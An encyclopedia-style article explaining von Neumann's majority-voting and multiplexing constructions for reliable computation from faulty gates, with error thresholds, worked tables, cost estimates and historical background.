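# Von Neumann's construction of reliable computation from unreliable components

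## Why long computations with faulty parts go wrong

Von Neumann's construction of reliable computation from unreliable components is a pair of methods for building a computing machine that gives dependable answers even though its parts sometimes fail. The mathematician John von Neumann presented both methods in lectures in 1952 and published them in 1956. They need a great many parts, and they work only if those parts are already fairly reliable. AI safety researchers have since borrowed the idea to combine many AI agents that each misbehave occasionally into a group that misbehaves more rarely.

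In September 1948 von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, estimated that a typical job for a fast computer took about a billion elementary steps in sequence. A radar set also goes through billions of steps, but a mistake there usually spoils only that step's small share of the total. In a computer one wrong step can ruin the entire answer, and he guessed that nearly 30 per cent of steps were of that kind. Elsewhere in the paper he raised the count to 10¹² operations. Engineers considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed about once in 10⁹ operations, so relays of that quality would make roughly a thousand errors during the computation.

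Brains gave reason to think that long computations could tolerate faulty parts. Von Neumann estimated that a person's nerve cells fire about 10²⁰ times in total over a normal lifetime, and the organism copes with malfunctions as they occur. Computer engineers of the time instead stopped the machine at the first sign of a fault and looked for the bad part.

### Gates, circuits and depth

A gate (von Neumann called it an "organ") takes a few yes/no inputs and gives one yes/no output. Lines carry the output of one gate to the inputs of others. A line may branch and feed several gates, but two lines may not merge into one input.

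The familiar gates are AND, OR and NOT, but designers can also use just one type. A NAND gate, which von Neumann called the "Scheffer stroke", has two inputs and outputs "no" only when both are "yes". A NAND with the same line fed into both inputs acts as NOT. A NAND followed by that NOT acts as AND, and a NAND with a NOT on each input acts as OR. A majority gate has three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them hold. It acts as AND when one input is fixed at "no" and as OR when one is fixed at "yes". It cannot produce NOT by itself, because switching an input from "no" to "yes" never switches the output from "yes" to "no". Von Neumann solved this by carrying each message on two lines, exactly one of which is on at any time, so that swapping the lines acts as NOT.

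A network of gates can be a circuit, in which one gate's output may feed many gates, or a formula, in which it feeds only one, so the gates form a tree. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) defines a formula as such a tree, with the inputs at the leaves and the final gate at the root. The depth of a circuit or formula is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

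Four NAND gates can check whether two inputs a and b differ. The first receives a and b, the second receives a and the first gate's output, the third receives b and the first gate's output, and the fourth combines the outputs of the second and third. The depth is three. This circuit is not a formula, because the first gate feeds two others. A formula for the same task needs a second copy of that gate, making five in all. The extra gate makes errors easier to analyse, because an error in either copy affects only one branch, whereas an error in the circuit's shared gate corrupts both.

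### The simplest fault model

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, assumed that every gate gives the wrong output with the same probability ε in each operation, whatever the rest of the network is doing and whatever has gone wrong elsewhere. The number ε is the gate error. Lines carry their signals faithfully, so all the trouble comes from gates. The faults are also passing ones: a gate that errs now is as good as ever at its next operation. (Unger separates these "soft errors" from the case of a part that does not work at all.)

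We can assume ε is below one half, because a gate that is wrong 70 per cent of the time computes the opposite function with an error rate of 30 per cent. At exactly one half, the gate is useless because its output is as random as a coin toss.

Von Neumann assumed that gates fail independently, though he did not think this was true of real machines. He described a wider assumption that he called "a good deal more realistic", in which faults may depend on each other and on the state of the network so long as no gate's chance of failing ever exceeds ε. Work on noisy circuits still starts from independence. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) does too.

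The effect of a single faulty gate takes one line of algebra. Suppose the output would be "yes" with probability x if the gate were perfect. The real output is "yes" either because the perfect output was "yes" and the gate worked, or because it was "no" and the gate slipped:

(1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x) = (1 − 2ε)x + ε.

If ε is 1 per cent, the gate changes a probability of 0.9 to 0.892. It multiplies the probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, and this shrinkage is the main reason long computations with faulty parts go wrong.

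### A loop that loses its bit

Von Neumann's illustration is the simplest memory there is. Lead a gate's output back to its own input, so that once a "yes" has entered the loop it keeps going round. With a perfect gate the loop holds its one bit for ever. Now let the gate err with probability ε on every cycle, and write ρₛ for the probability that the loop still holds the right value after s cycles. The value is right after the next cycle if it was right and the gate worked, or if it was wrong and the gate slipped:

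ρₛ₊₁ = (1 − ε)ρₛ + ε(1 − ρₛ).

Subtract one half from both sides and the equation simplifies to

ρₛ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(ρₛ − ½).

Each cycle multiplies the distance from one half by the same factor. If the loop starts out certainly right, then after s cycles

ρₛ = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

| Cycles | Right, with ε = 1% | Right, with ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 68.2% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 56.6% | 90.9% |
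| 200 | 50.9% | 83.5% |
| 500 | 50.0% | 68.4% |

With a gate that works 99 times in 100, the memory is right only 68.2 per cent of the time after 50 cycles. The chance of no error in those cycles is 60.5 per cent, and the remaining 7.7 points come from runs in which the gate made an even number of errors, which cancelled out. Better parts delay the decay but do not stop it. A gate with a tenth of the error rate keeps the memory equally reliable for about ten times as many cycles.

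The loop's end state matters more than how quickly it gets there. Its probability of error ends up at one half whether it started with "yes" or "no", so somebody who reads the line after 500 cycles learns next to nothing about what went in. Von Neumann stressed that the difficulty is "not so much that incorrect information will be obtained" as that the results become irrelevant. If the loop ended up reliably wrong, an engineer could put a NOT after it and have a working memory.

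A chain of 500 gates, each meant to pass its input along, behaves like one gate whose output is fed back to its input 500 times, so the table also applies to depth. Gates with several inputs can do worse, because each input can bring in an error. If a majority gate fails with probability ε and each of its three input lines is wrong with probability at most η, von Neumann's general bound on the output's error is ε + 3η. With perfect inputs at the start and ε at 1 per cent, the bound over five levels is 1, 4, 13, 40 and then 121 per cent. By the fifth level it guarantees nothing, although real errors may grow more slowly than this worst case.

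### Why one vote at the end is not enough

Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, rejected the remedy of running the whole computation several times and taking the majority answer. He described the problem as "Who will watch the watchman": unreliable parts would also have to take the vote, so that vote would need another vote to check it, and so on.

Von Neumann pointed out that a machine that delivers its answer on a single line can be no more reliable than the gate driving that line. This last gate errs with probability ε however good its inputs are. If the inputs would lead a perfect last gate to the wrong answer with probability θ, the machine's error probability is ε + (1 − 2ε)θ, which is never smaller than ε. For example, if each gate fails in 1% of its operations, the machine's answer will be wrong at least 1% of the time.

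An error of 1 per cent might be tolerable, but in a deep computation each copy's output may be close to random, which is a worse problem because voting then barely helps. Take three copies of the 50-gate chain at ε = 1 per cent. Each is wrong with probability η = 0.318, and at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, about 0.239. The voter's own faults raise that to 0.244. The vote therefore raises the chance of a right answer only from 68 to 76 per cent, using three times the equipment. With chains of 500 gates, each copy is right with probability 0.50002, and the vote raises that to 0.50003.

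More copies would help in principle, but even with a perfect voter, it takes about 2.4 billion copies of the 500-gate chain for the majority answer to be correct roughly 98 per cent of the time. That number quadruples with about every 34 gates added to the chain. Counting the votes is also a long computation that would have to run on faulty gates.

If every run of a computation has a probability of being correct that exceeds one half by a fixed margin, the error of the majority answer falls exponentially with the number of runs, as *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) notes. This is why theorists usually define reliable computation as keeping the error below some fixed δ, less than one half, for functions of any size. The main difficulty is maintaining that margin as the computation gets deeper.

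The problem is worse for machines that break down permanently. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, considered a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which it survives with probability 0.37. Three such computers with a perfect voter survive with probability only 0.31. Their model counts a broken machine as wrong, so a copy can be right less than half the time, and voting then lowers reliability. In von Neumann's noisy chains, the probability of being right never falls below one half, so voting can stop helping but does no harm. In both cases, the remedy is to put the redundancy inside the machine, at the level of small parts, and remove errors while they are still few. Von Neumann did this first by voting at every step, and then by carrying each message on a bundle of lines, which also removes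 the single last gate.

### Where the lectures came from

Gell-Mann and Keith Brueckner had worked on voting the year before, in Illinois. In *Work on Radar System at the University of Illinois*, Gell-Mann recalled spending the summer of 1951 in Urbana on a classified project to develop radar defence against air attack. The physicist Sidney Dancoff had invited them both, and set them the problem of making a reliable computer out of very unreliable parts. In a 1997 Web of Stories interview, *Trying to make a reliable computer out of unreliable parts*, Gell-Mann said their approach was to do each problem three times, take a majority vote, and repeat this many times, with the voting units connected more or less at random. They assumed parts that were right only slightly more than half the time, and hoped to prove that the errors would shrink exponentially as they added units. A 2012 blog post,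 *Reliable Organization of Unreliable Components*, quotes the book *Turing's Cathedral* as saying the parts were right 51 per cent of the time.

Von Neumann came as a paid consultant for about a day. Gell-Mann remembered him solving the cubic equation for the majority vote in his head and endorsing the exponential claim without proving it. A proof may not have been possible, because von Neumann later calculated that a majority gate that errs one time in six or more cannot keep the error rate down. The scheme therefore fails if the voting units are as unreliable as the other parts.

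Von Neumann then gave the five lectures at the California Institute of Technology between 4 and 15 January 1952. R. S. Pierce took notes, von Neumann revised them, and the text appeared in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. Gell-Mann felt that the text gave too little credit, with a footnote for the majority voter and nothing for the general idea. He seems to have misremembered the details, because von Neumann's introduction thanks both men for "some important stimuli" and credits them with suggesting the NAND gate as a basic part. A page later, von Neumann introduces the majority gate without naming anyone. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch instead traced the work to a caveat that he and Walter Pitts had made, that nerve nets ought to keep working under small disturbances. Both accounts can be true, and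 the 1948 lecture shows that von Neumann was worrying about error before the summer in Urbana.

McCulloch reported that von Neumann was unhappy with his work because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. In the lectures, von Neumann called his treatment of error "unsatisfactory and ad hoc". He wanted a thermodynamical theory of error, modelled on Leo Szilard's and Shannon's work on information. He had given a reason in 1948, when he argued that once every logical step can fail with some small probability, the number of steps matters and logic moves closer to Boltzmann's statistical physics. Physicists later took up part of that programme. *Computing with Noise* (2009) and *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) apply the methods of statistical physics to large random networks of noisy gates. The first treats the breakdown of reliable computation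 as a phase transition.

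## Three copies and a majority vote at every step

In von Neumann's first construction, three separate copies of the work so far feed a majority gate after each step of the computation, and the next step uses the gate's output. Because the majority gate can itself fail, the scheme works only if voting removes more error than the gate adds.

### What one vote does to the error

Suppose that three lines feed a majority gate and that all three should carry the same value. Each is wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent. Exactly two lines are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η), and all three with probability η³. A perfect majority gate would therefore give the wrong output with probability

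3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

A real gate also slips with probability ε. Putting 3η² − 2η³ in place of x in the earlier formula for a single faulty gate, (1 − 2ε)x + ε, gives the output error:

f(η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When the error probability η of each input line is small, the majority vote reduces it to roughly 3η², so an input error of 1 per cent shrinks to about 0.03 per cent before the gate adds its own error probability ε. This reduction depends on the lines agreeing when nothing goes wrong and on their errors being independent. Von Neumann saw no chance of controlling error unless the design met both conditions throughout the network.

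### Where repeated votes lead

Each majority vote combines three independent lines into one. A second round needs three of these voted lines, which takes nine original copies, and a third round needs 27. Each round applies f to the error rate left by the previous round. The table starts with copies that are wrong 20 per cent of the time.

| Rounds of voting | Error, with ε = 1% | Error, with ε = 20% |
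|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 1.07% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 1.03% | 37.2% |

The error settles near 1.03 per cent with the better gates. With the worse ones, every round of voting, including the first, raises it closer to 50 per cent.

The reason is easiest to see in terms of the error's distance from one half, d = ½ − η. Substituting this into f shows that one vote changes d to

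(1 − 2ε)(3d/2 − 2d³).

The second bracket gives the effect of a perfect vote. The factor 1 − 2ε is the same shrinkage that wiped out the memory loop. A perfect vote's proportional gain is largest when its inputs are close to coin tosses, because d³ is then negligible and the vote multiplies the distance by almost 3/2. Even this gain outweighs the shrinkage only if (3/2)(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be below 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or more, every round reduces the distance, and the error approaches one half whatever its starting value.

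Below 1/6 there is a distance at which gain and loss balance. It satisfies (1 − 2ε)(3/2 − 2d²) = 1, and the error there is

η₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))), or about ε + 3ε² when ε is small.

The ε is the last voter's own fault rate. The 3ε² is the chance that two of its three inputs are wrong, since there are three pairs and each input is wrong with probability about ε. Von Neumann reached the same result by solving f(η) = η. One solution is always one half, and dividing it out leaves a quadratic. Sun shortens the argument by checking only the condition for that quadratic to have real solutions.

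Repeated votes bring any starting error below one half to η₀, even one smaller than η₀. With ε at 10 per cent, η₀ is 14.6 per cent, so a vote among copies that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time raises the error to 10.6 per cent. If the copies start out wrong more than half the time, repeated votes bring the error to 1 − η₀ instead, because they reinforce the value most copies hold, which in that case is wrong.

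The settling level η₀ is close to ε for good gates but rises steeply as they get worse, from 5.9 per cent at ε = 5 per cent to 31.1 per cent at ε = 15 per cent. The error also approaches this level more slowly when the gates are worse. Near η₀, each round multiplies the remaining excess by 6ε, so a round removes 94 per cent of the excess at ε = 1 per cent but only 10 per cent at ε = 15 per cent. Gates just under the limit of 1/6 therefore need many rounds to reach an error that is still high.

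Majority votes with more inputs can tolerate more noise. By Sun's formula, a five-input majority gate multiplies small distances by up to 15/8, which raises the limit from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent.

### Adding the gates that compute

Voting only preserves a value. A computation also needs gates that combine different messages, and the inputs to such a gate may disagree even when everything works. For example, a majority gate acts as AND when one input is fixed at "no". If the other two inputs are correctly "yes" and either one flips, the output is wrong, because there is no spare copy to outvote the error. The error probabilities of the two inputs therefore add up.

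Von Neumann used his general bound, ε + 3η, for these gates. The bound is crude, but it holds even when the input errors depend on each other. Such dependence is possible here because the lines entering a computing gate may come from the same copies of the earlier network and share their faults.

The network alternates between the two kinds of work, in what Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, call computation levels and error-correction levels. Von Neumann proved that it works by induction on depth. He fixed an error level η₁ and claimed that any network has an equivalent in which each output line is wrong with probability at most η₁. If the network has no gates, its outputs come straight from the inputs and there is nothing to prove. For a deeper network, the argument goes as follows:

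1. Remove the final layer of gates. What remains is one level shallower, so by assumption it has an equivalent whose output lines each have an error of at most η₁.
2. Build three copies of that equivalent from separate gates and feed the same inputs to all of them.
3. For each output line, let a majority gate vote on the three copies. The copies share no gates, so their errors are independent, and the voted line has an error of at most f(η₁).
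4. Feed the voted lines to the final gates that step 1 removed. Their outputs have an error of at most ε + 3f(η₁).

The claim therefore holds at the new depth, and at every depth after it, provided that

ε + 3f(η₁) ≤ η₁.

An error level η₁ that satisfies this condition exists only if ε is below about 0.73 per cent. At that limit η₁ is 6 per cent. For smaller ε, the lowest possible η₁ is about 4ε + 144ε². The lectures print 152, but the algebra gives 144. The 4ε term comes from faults in the final gate and in the three voters that feed it.

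In von Neumann's example, each gate has an error rate of 0.41 per cent, and the final error stays within 2 per cent. Voting reduces a 2 per cent error on each line to 0.53 per cent. The next computing gate can at most triple this and add its own 0.41 per cent, which brings the error back to just under 2 per cent. The cycle can repeat for as many levels as the computation needs.

### Why the two limits differ

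A voter can improve on its inputs only if its own error is below the limit of 1/6. Von Neumann's inductive condition is stricter, because one vote must undo a possible tripling of the error at the computing gate. Gates with an error of 1 per cent do not meet this condition. One vote lowers a line error of 6 per cent to 2.0 per cent, but the next computing gate raises the bound on the error to 7.0 per cent, and the bound keeps rising from level to level. With votes alone, the error would settle at 1.03 per cent.

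Von Neumann wrote that the figure of 0.73 per cent has "no absolute significance", since a designer can relax it by voting more than once between computing levels. Two votes are enough for the gates with a 1 per cent error. The first vote reduces a line error of 4.2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the second reduces it to 1.07 per cent, and the next computing gate raises it to at most 4.2 per cent. Voting twice requires nine copies per level instead of three.

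Under the same additive bound, unlimited voting would extend the method to gate errors of about 9.5 per cent. The rest of the gap up to 1/6 arises because the bound overestimates the error. When a majority gate's correct inputs are two "yes" and one "no", its output can go wrong only if one of the two "yes" lines flips, so only two of the three possible line errors matter. Counting only those two doubles the limit for a single vote, to about 1.5 per cent.

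At high noise the bound is even further from the truth. If three inputs are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, it gives an error of 60 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss. In *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, Pippenger (1988) instead calculated the exact error for a parity gate, which outputs "yes" when an odd number of its three inputs are "yes". He found this to be the worst case for a computing gate, since any single wrong input makes the output wrong. With the same input error rates, and errors that are independent, a perfect parity gate is wrong 39.2 per cent of the time. That is high but still below one half, and enough votes can recover from it if the gate error is below 1/6.

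The number of voting levels needed becomes very large as ε approaches 1/6. If ϑ = 1/6 − ε, Pippenger estimates about (1/3ϑ) ln(1/ϑ) voting levels for each computing level, or roughly 250 at ε = 16 per cent. The method still works for any ε below 1/6, and Evans and Schulman credit Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller with proving in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas of three-input gates.

### What it costs

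A telephone relay that failed once in 10⁹ operations would easily pass even the 0.73 per cent test. The obstacle for real machines was the number of parts. In von Neumann's construction, the last computing gate appears once, everything that feeds it appears three times, everything one level further back nine times, and a gate ten levels back 59,049 times. He estimated that the construction multiplies the number of gates by about 3^µ for a computation of depth µ.

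Von Neumann took a depth of 160 as an example and remarked that this was not excessive even for a conventional calculation. The number of components is then multiplied by 3¹⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which he compared to the supposed number of electrons in the universe. At a depth of 200 the factor is about 10¹⁹ times larger. Using a loop does not reduce the depth, because each pass through it counts. He concluded that the procedure was impractical, and Shannon agreed that it was only "of logical importance". Shannon described the increase as exponential in the number of components in the original machine, but by von Neumann's count it is exponential in the depth. A network with many gates working side by side therefore needs far fewer additional components than a long chain with the same number of gates.

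Better gates reduce the number of copies needed because the designer can vote less often. Pippenger estimated that, as ε falls, the number of computing levels per level of voting grows like half the base-3 logarithm of 1/ε. With gates as good as the relay, the additive bound allows eight computing levels between votes. Over those levels the line error grows from about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and one vote brings it back down. A computation of depth 160 then needs about 20 rounds of voting, and the earliest gates appear 3²⁰ times, or about 3.5 billion. This is far fewer copies than voting at every level would require, but the number still grows exponentially with depth. For the billion sequential steps that von Neumann had considered typical in 1948, the number of copies would have more than 50 million digits.

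Engineers who later used triplication chose the size of the copied unit to suit the job. Lyons and Vanderkulk let it be anything from a single gate to a complete computer. Larger units mean fewer votes, but each unit is more likely to fail before its result reaches a voter.

The exponential growth arises because each vote takes three lines with independent errors and produces only one. The next vote also needs three independent lines, but splitting that one output into three would copy any error to every branch. Von Neumann's first construction gets the independent lines by building everything upstream again, whereas his second avoids the exponential growth by never reducing the message to a single line.

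## Multiplexing: bundles of lines and restoring stages

Von Neumann's second construction, which he called multiplexing, carries every message on a bundle of N lines throughout the computation, with N usually in the thousands. All the lines in a bundle should have the same value, but in practice a few will be wrong.

Von Neumann used a threshold Δ, set below one half, to interpret a bundle whose lines disagree. The bundle means "yes" if at least a fraction 1 − Δ of its lines are on, and "no" if at most a fraction Δ are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. With 1,000 lines and Δ at 7 per cent, the bundle means "yes" when 930 or more lines are on and "no" when 70 or fewer are on. A single gate failure changes only one line, which does no harm unless many other gates fail at the same time.

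### Computing on bundles adds errors

To compute on bundles, the designer replaces each gate with an executive stage, which consists of N gates working in parallel. The first gate takes line 1 from each input bundle, the second takes line 2, and so on, and their N outputs form the output bundle.

Von Neumann's example uses majority gates and bundles of five lines, with Δ at one fifth, so a bundle with four lines on still means "yes". Suppose two of the three input bundles have four lines on and the third has none. Two of the three inputs mean "yes", so the output should too. But since the third bundle is off, each gate's output is on only if both of its other inputs are on. If the off lines in the first two bundles go to different gates, two gates' outputs are off, and only three of the five output lines are on. This is a malfunction even though every gate worked correctly. If the off lines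 fall at random, they go to different gates four times in five. Otherwise they go to the same gate, and the output still has four lines on.

The same thing happens on average in larger bundles. When two bundles carry one value and the third carries the other, the share of wrong lines in the output is about the sum of the shares in the two bundles that match. Three such steps in a row can raise the share of wrong lines from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. When all three bundles carry the same value, the output usually has a smaller share of wrong lines than the inputs, because a gate gives a wrong output only if at least two of its input lines are wrong. Von Neumann used this case to build a stage that removes errors.

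### A stage that only removes errors

The restoring stage takes in one bundle and puts out another of the same size with the same message. It splits each line into three branches, shuffles the 3N branches, and feeds them in threes to N majority gates. If a share α of the incoming lines are on, the share of outgoing lines that are on is about

3α² − 2α³.

This is the formula for a single majority vote in the first construction, but it now describes the share of lines in a bundle instead of the probability that one line is wrong. With perfect gates, successive restoring stages would reduce the share of wrong lines from 20 per cent to 10.4, then 3.0, then 0.3 per cent. Each stage moves a bundle towards "yes" if more than half its lines are on and towards "no" if fewer than half are.

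Faulty gates limit how clean the bundle can get. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) describes the restoring stage as reducing the share of wrong lines from below 5ε to below 2ε. If ε is 1 per cent, for example, a bundle with 5 per cent of its lines wrong comes out with about 1.7 per cent wrong.

When a wrong line is split, all three branches still carry its error. But each branch goes to a different gate, where branches from two other lines usually outvote it.

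### Why the lines need shuffling

Without the shuffle, all three branches of a line would go to the same majority gate, which would receive three identical inputs and could never correct an error. The formula 3α² − 2α³ applies when each gate's inputs are like random picks from the bundle. Later stages need their own shuffles for the same reason. *The role of quantum measurements in physical processes and protocols* (2017) describes the remedy as regrouping the bits into new triples before every correction.

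Von Neumann illustrated the danger with a memory made of NAND gates. If a gate's output feeds both of its own inputs, the line alternates between on and off, and the loop stores one bit by being on at either the even or the odd moments. One error swaps the two, and the loop loses its memory of everything before it. Without a shuffle, a bundle of N such loops is N separate memories, each losing its bit at the rate calculated earlier for a single loop. With ε at 0.5 per cent, more than 7 per cent of the lines would be wrong by the sixteenth cycle, however large N is. If the gates take their inputs from shuffled lines, the share of wrong lines instead alternates between about 0.5 and 1.5 per cent.

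The shuffle is a fixed pattern of wiring that the designer chooses once. Von Neumann thought it plausible that most "complicated" patterns would work. He also surmised that a specific pattern would work, one that labels each line with a string of binary digits and sends it to the position whose label has the last digit moved to the front. *Making Classical Ground State Spin Computing Fault-Tolerant* (2010) calls this part of his analysis "not quite satisfactory" because it relies on a random permutation.

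*Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* points to explicit patterns in a later survey by Pippenger, but notes that they are still not local, so some wires must reach far across the machine. According to *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements* (2016), researchers studied grids of noisy cells that interact only with their neighbours because they wanted to avoid long wires.

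### Restoring with NAND gates alone

For the full statistical analysis von Neumann switched to NAND gates, because two inputs are easier to analyse than three. A restoring layer of NAND gates splits each line into two branches, shuffles them, and feeds them in pairs to N gates. A gate's output is off only when both its inputs are on, so the share of lines that are on goes from α to 1 − α². This reverses the message. A second layer reverses it again, and the two together take α to

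1 − (1 − α²)² = 2α² − α⁴.

If 90 per cent of the lines are on, the first layer leaves 19 per cent on and the second 96.4 per cent. If 10 per cent are on, the two layers reduce that to 2.0 per cent. The point that divides "yes" from "no" moves from one half to (√5 − 1)/2, or 61.8 per cent, the value of α that the two layers leave unchanged. A bundle with 60 per cent of its lines on therefore drifts towards "no". This asymmetry does little harm, because a bundle that is working properly stays well away from the dividing point.

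An executive stage of N gates followed by these two restoring layers replaces each NAND gate, using 3N gates in total. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) lists the requirements for this unit. At most a fraction Δ of the output lines may be on if both input bundles carry "yes", and at least a fraction 1 − Δ must be on for the other three combinations of "yes" and "no". If every unit meets these requirements with high probability, its output is good enough to be the next unit's input, and the machine can be as deep as the designer wants.

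### How large the bundle has to be

The output share varies from one operation to the next for two reasons. More or fewer gates may fail, and the wrong lines in the two inputs may happen to meet at the same gates more or less often. Let a and b be the shares of lines that are on in the two input bundles. When N is large, the share that is on in the output approximately follows a normal distribution with

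mean = (1 − 2ε)(1 − ab) + ε,

variance = [(1 − 2ε)² a(1 − a) b(1 − b) + ε(1 − ε)] / N.

The mean is the earlier formula for one faulty gate, with 1 − ab as the chance that a perfect NAND gate would be on. The standard deviation shrinks as 1/√N, so a bundle a hundred times larger has a tenth of the spread. With ε at 0.5 per cent and N at 10,000, about 50 gates fail in each layer at each operation, with a standard deviation of about seven. A restoring layer follows the same formulas with b equal to a.

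Von Neumann printed the results of his calculation without the working, but these formulas are enough to follow the hardest case. He found that the best choice for Δ was 7 per cent. The hardest case is then two "yes" bundles that are each only just acceptable, with 93 per cent of their lines on. The correct output is "no". With ε at 0.5 per cent, the average shares are:

| Point in the unit | Lines on | Message it should carry |
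|---|---|---|
| Each input bundle | 93% | yes |
| After the executive stage | 13.9% | no |
| After the first restoring layer | 97.6% | yes |
| After the second restoring layer | 5.2% | no |

The executive stage's output would count as a malfunction if it were the final result. The restoring layers reduce the share of wrong lines to 5.2 per cent, lower than in either input.

If ε is 1.07 per cent, the same calculation ends at 7.0 per cent instead of 5.2. The unit then only just returns the bundle to its starting level, and a larger N does not help, because it reduces the spread without changing the average. This value of ε is von Neumann's limit for the design. Unger proved that the limit for NAND gates in general is higher, about 8.9 per cent for formulas.

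Below the limit, N determines how often chance fluctuations push a bundle into the undecided zone. At ε = 0.5 per cent, the average output is 1.8 percentage points outside that zone. Von Neumann gave this margin as 0.062√N standard deviations, which is about two for 1,000 lines and more than six for 10,000. He also tabulated the probability of malfunction for several values of N. Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, found an error in the approximate formula printed above the table and recalculated the values.

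| Lines per bundle | Malfunction, as von Neumann printed it | Malfunction, as Godfrey recalculated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

The two columns differ by a factor of less than five even at 25,000 lines. Rounding may be the cause, since a coefficient of 0.063 instead of 0.062 gives almost exactly the printed values. Both columns also use an approximation that is slightly too high for small bundles. The normal distribution itself gives about 2.5 per cent for 1,000 lines.

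For large bundles, either column implies that making malfunctions ten times rarer takes between 1,100 and 1,200 more lines, whatever the current malfunction rate. The bundle therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations. *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits* (2025) gives the size of the whole circuit as order V log V, where V is the size of the original.

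### A computer with 2,500 tubes

Von Neumann summarised the method as a recipe for building a machine from NAND gates with an error of 0.5 per cent:

1. Design the network as if every gate were perfect.
2. Estimate m, the number of gate operations in the whole computation, counting each repeated use of a gate. Divide the error probability that the final result may have by m.
3. Find the bundle size N at which one multiplexed gate malfunctions with no more than that probability.
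4. Replace every line with a bundle of N lines, and every gate with an executive stage and its restoring layers.

The division in the second step is safe because the chance that at least one of m operations malfunctions is at most m times the chance that a given one does.

Von Neumann's first example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating on average once every 5 microseconds. He wanted an average of eight hours between errors. The tubes perform about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in that time, so each multiplexed operation may malfunction with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. He interpolated in his table to get a bundle size N of 14,000, which Godfrey's corrections barely change. Multiplexing uses 3N gates for each original one, so each tube becomes 42,000 gates and the machine needs 105 million.

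If errors occur eight hours apart on average, the chance of getting through any particular eight hours without one is only about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require errors to be about a hundred times rarer, which takes bundles of between 16,000 and 17,000 lines. Von Neumann noted that increasing N by a quarter, to 17,500, would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

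He also calculated the bundle size N for a human nervous system. Assuming 10¹³ basic units, each active ten times a second, and one serious error in 10,000 years, he got N = 28,000. If the 10¹³ units already include the copies, N falls to 23,000. Allowing an error every six months lowers it further, to 19,000. He concluded that a bundle of about 20,000 lines would be enough for any demanding but realistic requirement.

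### Who reads the answer

Von Neumann asked whether there were "other ways to interpret the problem" that would escape the limit set by a single last gate. In a multiplexed machine, the output is a bundle of N lines, and the machine fails only if too many of them are wrong. Each line still comes from a last gate that fails with probability ε, but one such failure affects only one of the N lines. The probability that the machine fails can therefore be far below ε.

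Someone or something still has to turn the bundle into a single "yes" or "no". If that reader is no more reliable than the gates, the old limit applies again. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* points out that the circuit that reads the repeated output must not make errors, since no further circuit checks it, and then assumes a reliable reader. McCulloch saw the same limit in the nervous system, where the last rank consists of the motor neurons that drive the muscles, and nothing after them can correct their errors.

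Later definitions of reliable computation include how the output is interpreted. *Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault Tolerance* (2021) defines a circuit as reliable if its output bundle is in an acceptable state whenever its input bundles were. Romashchenko (2005), in *Reliable Computations Based on Locally Decodable Codes*, studies a more general model in which the output is a word in an error-correcting code, and the circuit succeeds if that word decodes to the right answer.

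Reading the answer from the final bundle is a small task. If no more than 7 per cent of the lines are wrong, a line picked at random is right at least 93 per cent of the time, and a perfect majority vote among seven randomly picked lines is wrong less than once in a thousand readings. The task doesn't grow with the length of the computation, so the designer needs one very reliable device at the end instead of millions throughout the machine.

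### Too many parts for tubes, perhaps not for nerves

Von Neumann judged multiplexing "impractical for present technologies of componentry", but left open the possibility that future components would change this. At a logical depth of 160, multiplexing needs about 60,000 times as many gates as the original network, whereas he estimated that his first construction would need 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many. Even the smaller increase could mean a computer with 100 million tubes, which few engineers in 1952 would have considered building.

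Fifty years later, the prospect of very small and very unreliable electronic parts revived interest in the scheme. Han and Jonker (2002), in *A System Architecture Solution for Unreliable Nanoelectronic Devices*, considered chips made from devices that switch with single electrons, where stray charges would disable about one device in 1,000. They proposed bundles of only 250 lines. They also left out the separate restoring layers, because successive layers of NAND gates in the computation would already do some restoring. They estimated that a whole chip like this would work with a probability of 0.9.

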